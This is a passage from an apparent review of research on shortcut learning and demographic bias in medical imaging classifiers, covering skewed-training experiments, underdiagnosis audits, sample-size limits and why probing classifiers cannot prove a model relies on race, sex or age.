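For the diagnosis itself, they used only ADNI. They built two training sets skewed by sex and one skewed by race, each with a test set skewed the opposite way, and compared the results with those of networks whose training and test sets had a similar mix. Performance fell markedly with the sex skews, and more for patients with Alzheimer's disease than for healthy people. Accuracy generally rose for the combinations of sex and diagnosis that dominated the training data and fell for the rare ones, as expected if the networks relied on sex.

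The race result is weaker. ADNI had only 85 Black participants for the race classifier, so the researchers couldn't plant as strong a skew, and performance fell less. One of the two network types was also trained from scratch, and the researchers suggest it may have failed on Black patients with Alzheimer's disease because it had too few examples. That alternative explanation is hard to rule out with this design.

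The researchers also looked for evidence in heat maps, which estimate how much each brain region influenced a prediction. They subtracted the baseline network's ranking of regions from the skewed network's, did the same for a network trained to predict sex or race, and correlated the two sets of differences. For one network type the correlations were 0.85 and 0.59 for the two sex skews and 0.32 for race; for the other they were 0.66, 0.67 and 0.08. These figures are inflated because subtracting the same baseline from both rankings produces some correlation by itself. A permutation test that allowed for this supported the result for the first sex skew in both network types, but for the second in neither. It also supported the race result in the second network type, which is odd given a correlation of only 0.08.

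### How harm changes with the strength of the skew

Perfect or near-perfect skews are rare in practice, so Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues (2025) tested weaker ones in *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space*, a follow-up to the MRI study. They trained networks to detect pleural effusion on 10,000 CheXpert images, starting with 4,975 of women with effusion, 4,975 of men without it, 25 of men with it and 25 of women without it. They then increased the two smaller groups in steps until together they made up 40% of the training set.

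The researchers tracked worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of sex and diagnosis. It was far lower under the strongest skew than after balanced training, and it rose as exceptions became more common. In one type of network, a probe of the features predicted sex almost equally well in both cases, with an AUROC of 0.92 under the strongest skew and 0.91 after balanced training. The skew mainly changed whether that network relied on sex and had little effect on whether it encoded sex. In a second type of network, the probe's AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.76.

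Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, planted a 95% sex skew in the same collection. Their network reached an AUROC of 0.79 for effusion on balanced test data and 0.46 with the skew reversed. When they repeated the rare combinations of sex and effusion during training until all four combinations were equally common, the scores rose to 0.88 and 0.84. The skewed network also scored 0.79 on CheXpert's ordinary test images, where sex and effusion are almost unrelated. That score alone would not show a developer that the skew was the reason for the network's mediocre performance.

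They also varied the skew from 70% to 98%. On the X-rays, several remedies already outperformed ordinary training at 70 to 85%, which suggests that the ordinary network had begun to rely on sex. When they planted an artificial noise pattern in retinal scans, clear differences appeared only at about 90%. So there is no general level of skew below which a dataset is safe.

This experiment and that of Fay and colleagues may overstate the problem for an ordinary diagnostic network. Their baseline networks learned to predict sex and disease together from a shared encoder, so training led the encoder to develop features for sex. Jabbour and colleagues trained their networks on the diagnosis alone and still found large falls in performance, but the correlation they planted was perfect.

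Fay and colleagues also ran a version closer to clinical data, in which they planted only a sex skew and left age and other lung diseases as they occurred naturally. Accuracy was 85.4% with the skew, 71.5% on balanced data and 57.4% with the skew reversed. Reversing the skew therefore lowered accuracy by 28 percentage points, compared with 40 in the other version. The smaller drop may be partly due to the training set, which was more than twice as large.

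### Groups that are easy or hard to tell apart

Jabbour and colleagues suggested that sex did so much damage because it is one of the easiest attributes to read from an X-ray. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) generalized this idea in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, where separability means how easily a network can tell from an image which group a patient belongs to. They created a link between group and label by marking 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy, rather than by selecting patients. This imitates a group whose illnesses doctors often miss.

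Their argument starts from a rule of probability. For an image x and groups a,

P(sick | x) = Σ P(sick | x, a) × P(a | x)

where the sum runs over the groups. The last term is separability: it is close to 0 or 1 when the image reveals the group, and close to one half when the image says nothing about which of two equal groups the patient belongs to.

Suppose patients with a certain kind of image have a 60% chance of disease in either group, but a quarter of the sick patients in group B are mislabeled as healthy. In the training data, 45% of these images from group B are then labeled "sick", compared with 60% from group A. If the network can tell the groups apart, it predicts a 60% chance of disease for these patients in A and 45% in B, so with a threshold of 50% it misses the sick patients in B. If it can't tell them apart, it predicts the average, 52.5%, for everyone and flags both groups.

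In the second case, an image that implies a 55% chance of disease gets a score of about 48% in both groups, so the network now misses some patients in group A as well as group B. Jones and colleagues point out that comparing error rates between the groups would then show no gap, even though the faulty labels had made the network worse for everyone.

They tested the argument on eleven combinations of dataset and attribute. Separability ranged from an AUROC of 0.64, for sex in retinal photographs, to 0.99, for sex in MIMIC-CXR. When separability was below 0.9, the planted errors caused no significant loss of accuracy on correctly labelled test images. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group lost more accuracy as separability rose, and the other group was mostly unharmed.

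The pattern fits the argument, but the datasets differ in more than separability. All six combinations above 0.9 are chest X-rays, and all five below it are photographs of skin or the retina. Disease is also much more common in the X-ray data. In CheXpert, 91% of women's images count as diseased, so mislabelling a quarter of those diseased images corrupts about 23% of the women's labels. In the skin collection HAM10000, where 12% count as diseased, it corrupts about 3%. Jones and colleagues partly attribute the mislabelled groups' recovery to the small number of wrong labels. *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025) avoids part of this problem by using only mammograms, and reports that separability and group size have distinct effects. However, its groups differed in imaging hardware, so it doesn't show the same for demographic groups.

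### Simulated brains with a known bias

Real images always contain correlations that nobody has recorded, so a planted correlation is never the only one. Stanley, Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Towards objective and systematic evaluation of bias in artificial intelligence*, avoided this problem by generating the images. They slightly deformed a template of an average brain to create each of 2,002 simulated people. A local deformation in one region represented disease, and another in a different region marked membership of a group. The group included 70% of the people with the disease and 30% of those without it.

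Researchers made three versions of the dataset with the same people and the same disease: one without the group mark, one with the mark next to the diseased region, and one with the mark on the other side of the brain. They trained identical networks on each version from the same starting values, so any difference between the results must come from the mark.

With the mark next to the diseased region, the network found 93.9% of sick people in the marked group and 73.5% in the other. After subtracting the small gap that existed without any mark, the increase was 22 percentage points with the nearby mark and 17 with the distant one. Healthy people in the marked group also received more false alarms. Overall accuracy still rose from 84.8% without the mark to 87.7% with the nearby one, because the test set had the same skew as the training set and the shortcut worked for most people in it. A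 developer who chose between networks by overall accuracy on such a test set would choose the one with the shortcut.

Giving more weight to the rare combinations during training reduced the extra gap to less than one point, with overall accuracy at 84.3%. Training the encoder to discard group information reduced prediction of the group to chance, but left an extra gap of 12 points with the nearby mark. Stanley and colleagues suspect that the mark and the disease were too similar to separate fully. They also caution that the simulated groups don't represent real populations, and they tested only one network design.

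### Planted and natural skews compared

The odds ratio puts these skews on one scale. It divides the odds of disease in one group by the odds in the other, and equals 1 when there is no skew. The table's figures for natural skews come from the disease rates in Jones and colleagues and the rates by age given earlier.

| Skew | Rates in the two groups | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planted, sex and effusion, strongest (Achara and colleagues) | 99.5% and 0.5% | about 40,000 |
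| Planted, sex and effusion (Müller and Berens) | 95% and 5% | 361 |
| Planted, simulated group and disease (Stanley and colleagues) | 70% and 30% | 5.4 |
| Planted, sex and effusion, weakest (Achara and colleagues) | 60% and 40% | 2.3 |
| Natural, "No Finding" in CheXpert, ages 18–40 and over 80 | 20.5% and 3.7% | 6.7 |
| Natural, effusion in MIMIC-CXR, 60 or older and under 60 | 29.8% and 17.2% | 2.0 |
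| Natural, any disease in MIMIC-CXR, White and non-White | 70.9% and 62.7% | 1.4 |
| Natural, any disease in MIMIC-CXR, men and women | 70.8% and 67.1% | 1.2 |

The experiments with the most dramatic results used skews many times stronger than any in the lower half of the table. Most also planted a skew by sex, which has the weakest natural link to diagnosis. Jabbour and colleagues measured the natural correlations between patient attributes and the 14 labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and found correlations of at most 0.07 for sex but up to 0.24 for age. Age is therefore the likelier shortcut in ordinary chest X-ray models. Brown and colleagues did plant age skews, as part of an audit method.

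Müller and Berens defend the use of strong skews with the example of a widely used COVID-19 dataset, in which almost all the positive images came from one source and the negative ones from other hospitals. Networks trained on it responded to text markers and image borders. Extreme skews do therefore occur when developers merge collections, but this one was by source. It would be demographic as well only if the sources differed sharply in their patients' age, sex or race.

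The experiments with moderate skews are more relevant to ordinary models, but their results differ. In the simulated brains, there was a large gap in missed cases at an odds ratio of 5.4, which is within the natural range for the youngest and oldest patients. In the chest X-ray series of Achara and colleagues, worst-group accuracy had moved back towards the balanced result by the time the odds ratio had fallen to 2.3, close to the natural age skew for effusion. But that series varied only sex. A clinical dataset can combine modest skews by age, race, equipment and severity of illness, and none of these experiments measured the combined effect of several weak correlations.

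The size of each drop in performance also depends on the test set. The AUROC of 0.46 comes from a population in which a 95% skew was reversed, a change few hospitals would ever see. On ordinary Stanford patients, the same network had an AUROC of 0.79 with the planted skew and 0.88 after rebalancing.

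## Does a gap in error rates between groups show that a model relies on group membership?

A hospital that buys a model can count its mistakes, even though it cannot retrain it on skewed data. In the most common audit, auditors run the model on past patients' images, apply the same threshold to everyone, and compare the rates of missed cases and false alarms between groups.

Auditors count missed cases and false alarms separately because overall accuracy also depends on how common the disease is. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) describes a network that detects an enlarged heart in CheXpert images with a balanced accuracy of 0.70, which is the average of the shares of sick and healthy patients it gets right. The share of patients with the condition ranges from 10% to 24% across that dataset's recorded groups. Even if the network recognised 50%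 of the sick and 90% of the healthy in every group, its overall accuracy would be 86% in the group with the lowest share and 80% in the group with the highest.

### Missed disease in under-served groups

The best-known audit of this kind is by Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, the NIH collection and all three combined, which gave 707,626 images from 129,819 patients. Their measure was the share of images with a recorded disease that the network nevertheless labelled "No Finding":

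underdiagnosis rate = P(network outputs "No Finding" | group, disease recorded)

In MIMIC-CXR, the networks missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes. These rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. Hispanic women had a higher rate than White women, for example, and the highest rates were among patients under 20 who were also female, Black or on Medicaid. Women and young patients also had the highest rates in CheXpert and the combined data, but in the NIH collection the highest rates were among men and patients over 80. The researchers attribute the NIH result partly to small numbers, since only 37 of the relevant test images were from patients over 80. The NIH hospital also admits only patients whose illnesses it is studying.

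Later studies have measured the size of such gaps. In 2025, *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reported that underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR differed by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (Alluhaibi, 2026), a systematic review of 87 publications up to August 2026, cites measurements by Kurian and colleagues in CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. The share of sick patients who were correctly identified differed by 6 to 7 points between the sexes, 25 to 27 points by age and 23 to 28 points by race. But the review also cites Jackson, Yan and Malin, who found a racial gap in missed cases of only about 8 points. Alluhaibi examined five imaging studies closely and declined to average their results because the studies differed in the groups compared, the diseases, the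 thresholds and the quantity measured.

### The objection from prevalence, population and labels

Two critical comments on the 2021 study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2022. Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that differences between groups in the data could have produced the gaps. They distinguish three kinds:

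- **Population shift:** the groups differ in size or in characteristics such as age.
- **Prevalence shift:** diseases are more common in some groups than in others.
- **Annotation shift:** doctors record the same appearance as disease in one group and as healthy in another.

In CheXpert, 7 to 9% of White, Asian and Black women over 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 14 to 21% of those under 40. Bernhardt and colleagues would expect a single threshold to give unequal error rates in such data. Developers can correct for population and prevalence shift by resampling the data, reweighting it or adjusting thresholds, because the same signs indicate disease in every group. Annotation shift is harder to fix, and Bernhardt and colleagues think relabelling the images may be the only effective remedy.

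They also object that the training and test images came from a random split of the same collections, so any faults in the labels affect both. Suppose 400 of 1,000 patients in a group are sick, but doctors recorded 100 of the 400 as healthy. A perfect model flags all 400. An auditor who trusts the records would count no missed cases but 100 false alarms among the 700 patients recorded as healthy, a rate of 14%. A model that has learned the doctors' omissions flags only the 300 recorded cases, so it appears to make no errors even though it misses a quarter of the sick patients. An audit that relies on such records can therefore find a gap for a fair model and none for an unfair one.

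In this example, the faulty records increase the perfect model's false alarms but not its missed cases. Omissions in the test records therefore do not explain well the higher rate of missed cases that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues measured. Omissions in the training records could still have caused it, by teaching the networks to give one group lower scores. Test records that list healthy patients as sick could also produce such a gap. If 10% of the patients recorded as sick in one group were healthy, a perfect model would appear to miss 10% of cases in that group. Bernhardt and colleagues note that the software that labelled CheXpert achieved an F1 score of only 0.76 for "No Finding" when compared with radiologists.

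In the other comment, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*, Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) argue that researchers must account for other differences between patients before they attribute a gap to group membership.

The original researchers replied in the same journal. *Diagnosis*, a short news article in *The Pathologist* (Lee, 2022), reports that they accepted several points about prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to produce the "No Finding" label. They maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. That position is easier to defend than the claim that networks selectively underdiagnose certain groups, but neither shows that the networks relied on race, sex or age. Bernhardt and colleagues did not claim that the networks were fair.

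### How one threshold produces unequal errors

The heart failure example from the first section can also show how large a gap prevalence may cause. Heart failure affects 40% of older and 10% of younger patients, and a network that uses age gives everyone the correct probability. Let the evidence in an image be the natural logarithm of the factor by which it multiplies the odds of disease. Suppose that in both age groups this evidence follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, centred on +2 for sick patients and −2 for healthy ones. The network's score is then

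score = b + evidence

where b is the logarithm of the odds before imaging. It is −0.41 for older patients, whose odds are 2/3, and −2.20 for younger patients, whose odds are 1/9. A probability above 50% corresponds to a score above 0, so

miss rate = Φ(−(b + 2) / 2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The table compares this network with one that ignores age and starts everyone at the average odds of 1/3.

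| | Uses age, older | Uses age, younger | Ignores age, older | Ignores age, younger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick patients missed | 21% | 54% | 33% | 33% |
| Healthy patients flagged | 11% | 2% | 6% | 6% |
| Patients passed as healthy who are sick | 14% | 6% | 19% | 4% |
| AUROC within the group | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The network that uses age ranks patients equally well in both groups, yet it misses 54% of sick younger patients and 21% of sick older ones. It also raises fewer false alarms in younger patients. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found the same pattern, with fewer false alarms in the groups with more missed cases, and considered it consistent only with selective underdiagnosis. The pattern is evidence against random noise, which would increase both kinds of error. But it also arises when a network gives correct probabilities and the disease is rarer in one group, which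 lowers that group's scores.

They also found that the comparison tended to reverse when they measured the share of patients labelled healthy who were actually ill. That share tended to be lower among women and younger patients. The third row of the table shows the same reversal by age.

In the last two columns, the disease rates are the same as before, but a network that ignores age has no gap in error rates. A difference in prevalence therefore creates a gap only if it leads the network to score patients with the same true diagnosis differently in the two groups. This can happen if the network detects age and learns that disease is rarer in the young, which is reliance on age even if it is statistically correct in the training population. It can also happen if sick patients in the two groups have different conditions. In the "No Finding" task, "sick" covers many conditions, and Seyyed-Kalantari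 and colleagues found that missed patients were more likely to have a lung lesion and less likely to have fluid around the lungs than sick patients in general. A group with more of the hard-to-detect conditions would have more missed cases even if the network could not identify group membership.

More recent work suggests that the racial gaps on chest X-rays come largely from shifted scores. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* tested 117 classifiers, one for each pairing of nine public encoders with 13 diagnoses, separately in Boston and at Stanford. None had a statistically significant racial difference in AUROC at either hospital. But at one hospital, 107 had a significant racial difference in false alarms, with a median difference of 12 per 100 images without the condition. At the other, 54 did, with a median of 6. The same pattern appeared with encoders trained on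 racially balanced data and with an untrained encoder. The group with the fewest false alarms also tended to have the most missed cases.

A hospital could change the gap in error rates between groups by adjusting the model's decision thresholds, without retraining it. That change would not show whether the model responded to race, to how staff took the image, or to how ill the patients were.

### Separating the causes of a gap

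*Slicing Through Bias* (Olesen, Weng and colleagues, 2024) explains how a gap between men and women can arise without the network detecting sex. Networks that detect collapsed lung had performed differently for men and women even when trained on equal numbers of each. Olesen and colleagues trained networks on CheXpert and the NIH collection, grouped test images with similar features, and compared the groups with the most and least accurate predictions. One difference was the chest drain, the shortcut described in the first section. The networks gave images with a drain higher scores for collapsed lung, whether or not the lung was collapsed.

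In CheXpert, 23.0% of men without a collapsed lung had a chest drain, compared with 14.7% of women. AUROC differed significantly between the sexes on ordinary test data (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers made drains equally common in men and women (p > 0.1). A smaller gap may have remained, and the researchers mention other illnesses as a possible contributor. But the result suggests that much of the gap arose because the model relied on drains, not on sex. If so, removing information about sex from the network would leave the main cause in place.

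The table lists the main causes of a gap and a test for each.

| Possible cause | Further test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut based on the attribute | Change how strongly the model encodes the attribute | The gap changes with it |
| Shortcut based on something else, such as a drain | Make that feature equally common in every group's test images | The gap closes |
| Disease looks different or is milder in one group | Compare patients with equally severe disease, and have specialists read the images without knowing the group | The gap closes at equal severity, or specialists have the same difficulty |
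| Worse labels in one group | Have specialists relabel a random sample from every group, or use a later test result | Labels are wrong more often in one group, and correcting them changes the gap |
| Worse images in one group | Compare images with the same view, scanner and quality | The gap closes |
| Too few training cases in one group | Add cases from that group and retrain | The gap shrinks as cases are added |

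A lower AUROC within one group is a better sign that disease looks different in that group than unequal errors at one threshold, because shifting all of a group's scores by the same amount can change its error rates but not its AUROC. Alluhaibi cites a meta-analysis of models that diagnose skin disease, with AUROCs of 0.89 for lighter skin and 0.82 for darker skin. Changing the threshold would not close that gap. But darker skin is rarer in many training sets, so the gap could come from too few cases as well as from how disease looks.

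*From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) finds that radiologists disagreed about CheXpert images at generally low and similar rates across groups, with a larger difference by age. It concludes that label errors are probably not a major cause of the gaps. This is weaker evidence than relabelling the images would provide, because radiologists can agree and all be wrong, and the software that extracts labels from their reports also makes mistakes.

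Faulty labels can also affect error rates when developers use them to set the threshold. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability*, researchers corrupted the labels of mammograms from one scanner manufacturer. The share of positive cases found in that group was 0.898 when they chose the threshold using correct labels and 0.518 when they used corrupted ones. An auditor who saw only the second result might blame the network for a problem caused largely by the threshold.

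Comparing error rates between groups can also understate the harm from mislabelling, because accuracy can fall in both groups. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) reports an exception to the earlier finding that mislabelling one group has little effect on the other. In MIMIC-CXR, mislabelling patients of one sex lowered accuracy for the other sex too. The suggested reason is that the network learned a separate rule for each sex, so it had fewer examples from which to learn each rule.

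Bedside X-rays, which staff take from the front, magnify the heart and tend to show sicker patients. A group with more bedside images may therefore have different error rates because of image quality, illness or both. Even among images taken from the same view, the groups may differ in how sick they are. Lotter reduced a racial gap in missed cases by choosing a separate threshold for each view.

A model may perform worse on a group because the training data include too few cases from it. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the best performance in patients aged 40 to 64, with AUROCs of 0.883 in CheXpert, 0.938 in the NIH collection and 0.966 in PadChest, a Spanish dataset. It attributes the poorer results in younger and older patients to their smaller numbers in the training data. But age groups also differ in anatomy, disease and severity,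 so the pattern alone can't establish that the number of cases is the cause. Establishing that would require an experiment that changes the number of cases and little else.

Several of these causes can operate together, and their effects can cancel out, so equal error rates don't rule out reliance on group membership. For example, if a disease is harder to see in women, a model that raises its estimate of the probability of disease for every woman may miss the same share of sick patients in both sexes.

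### Ranking patients against the skew

A sharper test measures how well the model ranks sick patients from one group above healthy patients from the other. The auditor first calculates the AUROC for sick patients from the higher-prevalence group and healthy patients from the lower-prevalence group. If the model raises its scores for the higher-prevalence group, this AUROC increases. The auditor then calculates the AUROC for sick patients from the lower-prevalence group and healthy patients from the higher-prevalence group, which the same adjustment decreases. The difference between the two AUROCs measures how much the ranking depends on group membership or on something that accompanies it.

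In the heart failure example, the AUROCs for the network that uses age are

Φ((4 + 1.79) / 2.83) = 0.98 with the skew

Φ((4 − 1.79) / 2.83) = 0.78 against it

where 4 is the distance between the average evidence of sick and healthy patients, 1.79 is the difference in b between the age groups, and 2.83 is the standard deviation of the difference between two patients' scores. The gap is 0.20. The network that ignores age scores 0.92 both times, so its gap is zero. The ordinary AUROC within each group is also 0.92 for both networks and cannot tell them apart.

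Huang, McKay and Durr (2026), in *DDxBasis*, used this test to check a system that breaks a model's decisions down into a few contrasts between diagnoses. One contrast on NIH chest X-rays tracked view position, so they tested whether the model's predictions depended on it. The AUROC was 0.881 with the skew and 0.656 against it, a gap of 0.225 (95% confidence interval 0.210 to 0.242). They concluded that the model relied on view position. View position is not a demographic attribute, so this result is not evidence about reliance on age, sex or race, but an auditor could use the same procedure for them.

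Before seeing any results, Huang and colleagues decided to count a gap as reliance only if it was at least 0.05. The chest model's gap for film rotation was 0.046, just below that limit. They suspected that the black corners on rotated films caused the gap, but filling in the corners left it almost unchanged at 0.051. The model was therefore responding to something else about those images.

The test for view position leaves a similar question open. Patients X-rayed in bed tend to be sicker, so those with a given disease may have more severe signs of it, and those without it may have other conditions that look similar. Both would widen the gap even if the model ignored view position. A gap between the sexes could likewise reflect the effect of chest drains. Comparing patients with similar severity, treatment and equipment would reduce this problem but leave fewer patients in each comparison.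 Glocker and colleagues took a similar approach when they resampled test sets to even out age and disease rates between racial groups.

The expected gap also depends on how strong the skew is. In MIMIC-CXR, the odds of fluid around the lungs are about twice as high in patients aged 60 or older as in younger ones. If the evidence in the image were as strong as in the heart failure example, a network that used age correctly would score about 0.95 with this skew and 0.88 against it, so an auditor would need enough patients to detect a gap of about 0.07.

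### How many patients a subgroup audit needs

A miss rate is a proportion, so its approximate 95% confidence interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the measured rate and n is the number of sick patients in the group. With 50 sick patients and 10 missed cases, the rate is 20% and the margin is about 11 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 31%. At a measured rate of 50%, the margin is about 14 points. The margin for the difference between two groups of 50, each with a rate near 20%, is about 16 points. Such an audit could easily miss the gaps of 6 to 7 points that Kurian and colleagues reported between the sexes. For an observed gap of that size to be just distinguishable from zero, each group would need about 320 sick patients.

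Only patients who have a condition help to estimate a group's miss rate for it. In MIMIC-CXR, 1.8% of Black patients' images have the collapsed-lung label, so it takes about 2,800 images to find 50 with that label. Those 50 may come from far fewer than 50 people. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* reports about four images per patient in its MIMIC-CXR test set and resamples whole patients, because images of one person are not independent. If the correlation between errors on the same patient's images were 0.5, then 50 images at four per patient would carry about as much information as 20 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow from 11 to about 18 points.

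Comparing several groups adds another difficulty, because chance alone produces a gap between the best and worst groups even when the model is equally accurate for all of them. With four groups of 50 sick patients and a true miss rate of 20% in each, that gap would average about 12 percentage points.

The intervals that Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues report don't capture the uncertainty from which patients happened to be in the test set. They come from five training runs tested on the same images, so they reflect only how much the results vary with the random starting values. The researchers left out groups with 15 or fewer members, but with 16 sick patients and a miss rate of 20%, the margin of error would still be about 20 percentage points. This uncertainty is greatest for overlapping groups, where the researchers found some of the highest miss rates.

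Many publications give readers too little information to judge what a gap in error rates shows. Of the 87 that Alluhaibi reviewed, 83% report the size of each group, but only 44% give the uncertainty of the group results and 36% explain the threshold. 47% confirm that no patient's images appear in both the training and test data, and 22% examine overlapping groups.

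## Does finding demographic information inside a model show that the model relies on it?

Comparing error rates requires only a model's outputs. An auditor who also has access to the model's features can train a probe, a small predictor that takes the frozen features as input, to predict age, sex or race. Gichoya and colleagues used a probe to predict race from the features of a disease model, and warned that such models might use race in their decisions. Whether the probe's result supports that warning depends on what a probe measures.

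### How a probe works

1. The auditor takes a network trained to diagnose disease.
2. The auditor freezes the encoder, so its adjustable numbers no longer change.
3. The auditor replaces the disease head with a new head and trains it to predict the attribute, such as sex, from the same features.
4. The auditor measures the new head's AUROC on patients whose images played no part in training.

The new head can only reweight features that the encoder already produces. If it predicts sex well, the features contain information about sex. But a different head makes the diagnosis, and it may weight the features quite differently. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes this gap between what a probe finds and what a model uses as a main limitation of probes in research on language models, where early work largely assumed the two were the same.

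### Why a successful probe does not prove reliance

Suppose an encoder produces only two features for each X-ray. Let d be the strength of the signs of disease, and let a be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman. The features are

h₁ = d + a

h₂ = d − a

A disease head that gives each feature a weight of ½ computes ½h₁ + ½h₂ = d. A probe with weights of ½ and −½ computes a, so it identifies sex perfectly. Yet the disease head, which uses both features, gives zero weight to the direction that separates men from women, so a man and a woman with the same signs of disease get the same disease score.

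If the disease head had weights of 0.6 and 0.4 instead, its score would be d + 0.2a. The 0.2a term would raise every man's score and lower every woman's, so the head would be relying on sex. The probe would give the same result as before, because the features haven't changed.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives a similar example with a small network that adds three numbers. A probe can read the sum of the first two numbers from one unit and the third number from another. Both units have an output weight of zero, and the network's answer comes entirely from a different unit.

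Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, illustrate the problem with coloured shapes. Each item is blue or orange and is a cross or a circle, and two features describe it. They distinguish three scenarios:

- **A:** Colour depends on one feature and shape on the other. A network trained to recognise colour needs only the first feature, so a probe for shape fails.
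- **B:** Colour and shape both depend on both features, but in different combinations. The probe recognises shape perfectly, although shape is irrelevant to colour.
- **C:** Colour and shape go together, so a rule that separates the colours also largely separates the shapes. The probe succeeds, and the network may be using shape to recognise colour.

A successful probe rules out scenario A but cannot distinguish B from C. Glocker and colleagues therefore call success a necessary but not sufficient condition for reliance, and compare the probe to a medical test with 100% sensitivity and unknown specificity.

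In practice, a probe can miss demographic information that a model's features contain. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (2025) tested several kinds of probe on models trained on images and text. For race, a probe that compared each image with its nearest neighbours did little better than guessing on almost all the models, and a linear probe failed on some of them. A small neural network could still predict race from the same features. If the disease head is linear, a linear probe with enough data should normally find any demographic information that affects the diagnosis, because the probe could use the same weights as the head. When the disease head has several layers or the auditor has data from few patients, a failed linear probe is weaker evidence that the diagnosis doesn't rely on demographics.

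### How much of the racial gap remained after balancing the test set

Glocker and colleagues examined networks that detect 14 conditions, using 127,118 X-rays from 42,884 CheXpert patients and 183,207 from 43,209 MIMIC-CXR patients. They focused on the labels "No Finding" and pleural effusion. For each label, they set one threshold for all patients, chosen so that the network wrongly assigned the label to 20% of the images without it.

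They then resampled the test images so that the racial groups had equal sizes, similar ages and similar disease rates. For images without the label, the table gives the percentage to which the network wrongly assigned it. For "No Finding", this error means classifying a sick patient as healthy.

| Label and dataset | Black patients, original | Black patients, balanced | White patients, original | White patients, balanced |
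|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Finding, CheXpert | 23 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| No Finding, MIMIC-CXR | 25 | 21 | 19 | 20 |
| Effusion, CheXpert | 16 | 18 | 21 | 21 |
| Effusion, MIMIC-CXR | 15 | 16 | 22 | 22 |

Balancing removed the Black–White gap for "No Finding" in CheXpert and reduced it from 6 points to 1 in MIMIC-CXR. Most of the gap for effusion remained. After balancing, the networks found 72% of effusions in Black patients and 78% in White patients in CheXpert, and 80% and 85% in MIMIC-CXR.

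Glocker and colleagues conclude that the models are worse at detecting effusion in Black patients. The CheXpert results support this, with a balanced AUROC of 0.85 for Black patients and 0.87 for White patients. In MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC was 0.90 for Black patients and 0.89 for White patients. There, the network distinguished patients with effusion from those without it at least as well among Black patients, but it gave Black patients lower scores.

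The "No Finding" result suggests that race is not needed to explain most of that gap, but it does not show that the network ignores demographics. Black patients in both datasets are younger on average. A network that gives young-looking chests higher "No Finding" scores would therefore produce a racial gap that disappears when the groups have similar ages, even though the network still relies on age.

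The researchers also tested each network on the other hospital's images. The shifts stayed largely the same, so the researchers suggest that they come from the makeup of the test sets rather than bias in the models. But "No Finding" is more common among Black patients than White patients in both training sets (10% versus 8% in CheXpert, and 38% versus 29% in MIMIC-CXR), so both networks could have learned the same shortcut.

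### Probing encoders that never learned about race

To find out what a successful probe means, Glocker and colleagues applied the same probe to four encoders. One was trained to detect disease using images from all patients, and another using images from White patients only. A third was trained only on ImageNet, a collection of ordinary photographs. The fourth was untrained, with random weights. These are the AUROCs for race in CheXpert.

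| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The probe predicted race as well from the photograph encoder as from the disease encoder. Results for sex were similar, with AUROCs above 0.90 for the photograph encoder and for disease encoders trained on all patients or on men only. General-purpose image features are evidently enough for a new head to predict race or sex, so a successful probe on a disease model does not show that the model learned to detect either.

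Sutariya and Petersen go further and interpret the similarity between the disease and photograph encoders as a sign that the disease model learned a racial shortcut only to a minor degree, if at all. That does not follow, because a network can learn a shortcut by giving weight to demographic information its encoder already held, without encoding any more of it. Achara and colleagues saw this in one type of network when they introduced a sex skew, which changed the network's errors but barely changed how well a probe could detect sex.

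### Looking for race in the disease predictions

Glocker and colleagues tried two further methods that include the diagnosis in the comparison. One was multitask training, in which a single encoder feeds three heads that predict disease, sex and race. If race and disease were closely related in the features, learning to predict race should improve disease prediction. But the AUROCs for "No Finding" and effusion stayed within about 0.01 of the ordinary network's.

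This could also happen if the ordinary network already used race and therefore gained nothing from the extra labels. The researchers reply that its features would then reveal race about as well as the three-task network's do, but a probe on the ordinary network scored about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. This gap shows that the ordinary network held less demographic information, but even a little may be enough to shift its output scores.

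The errors also changed in a way that the AUROC did not show. In MIMIC-CXR, the ordinary network found 79% of effusions in Black patients and 84% in White patients, while the three-task network found 74% and 86%. Learning to recognise race may have widened the gap, although chance differences between training runs could have contributed.

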